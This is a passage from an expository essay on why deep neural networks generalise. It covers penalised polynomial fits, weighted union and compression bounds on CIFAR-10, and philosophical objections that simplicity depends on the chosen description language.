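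A polynomial shows how this works. Bach's polynomial of degree 15 fitted 20 points well and had an enormous error on fresh ones. Wilson adds a penalty of the form gamma^j·w_j² for the coefficient w_j of x^j, with gamma greater than 1, which penalises high powers more than low ones. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, and it becomes more complicated only when the data require it. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, at every sample size and on every curve tested. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also reproduced the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, which fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably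 well.

The weighted union bound turns the preference into a guarantee, and it treats true and random labels differently. Storing 50,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits. For a predictor with that description length and no training errors, the sharper form of the bound limits the risk to 90.0%, exactly its true risk. If another predictor in the same class fits all the true labels with a 5,000-bit description, the bound limits its risk to 6.7%. The bound depends on the description length of the predictor that training found, regardless of what else the class could have fitted. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard and co-authors, interprets weighted bounds in the same way and argues that we should expect a smaller error when a learner's bias matches the data well enough for a highly weighted predictor to fit them. Wilson concludes that deep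 learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation, though he does not claim that it is fully understood.

The most developed objection in 2026 comes from Sterkenburg and colleagues. Classical theory proves that a class with low capacity has a small generalisation gap for any data distribution. Newer accounts call individual predictors simple because they are smooth or have small weights or short descriptions, but this simplicity depends on the language used to describe them. If we swap the codewords of two predictors, the simple one becomes complex. The number of parameters is no better a guide, since the rules based on sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that compression bounds apply to individual predictors, but point out that these bounds are tight only if predictors that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen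 code. In their view, calling the predictors simple hides this assumption about the problem.

The theorem doesn't supply the assumption that the world is simple, as the objection says, but we need that assumption only to predict, before training, that a bound will be tight. Once a network fits the data and has a short description in a code fixed beforehand, the guarantee follows without it. The weighted bound is also closer to classical theory than the objection suggests, since the predictors with descriptions of at most b bits form a finite class. The bound doesn't explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks or why such networks fit real data.

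The looseness of the bounds also limits how much the compression argument explains so far. The data-free compression bound of 2022 on CIFAR-10 error was 58.2%, while ordinary networks err on about 5% of the images, so a network with ten times their error rate would also satisfy the bound. The bound also covers only the compressed network. If Nagarajan and Kolter are right, compression may have removed tiny distortions that were present in the original network.

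Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several explanations for why simple predictors fit. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find too strong to believe in general. Another is that people create the simple patterns when they select, classify and standardise data, though this hardly applies to text gathered from the internet. A third approach is to look for the reason in each domain separately. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images share particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and co-authors argue that the bias of standard networks towards simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data. If so, simplicity is not a general explanation, and a theory of why networks generalise would need to specify the kind of data it applies to, much as Gastpar and colleagues recommend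 for bounds.
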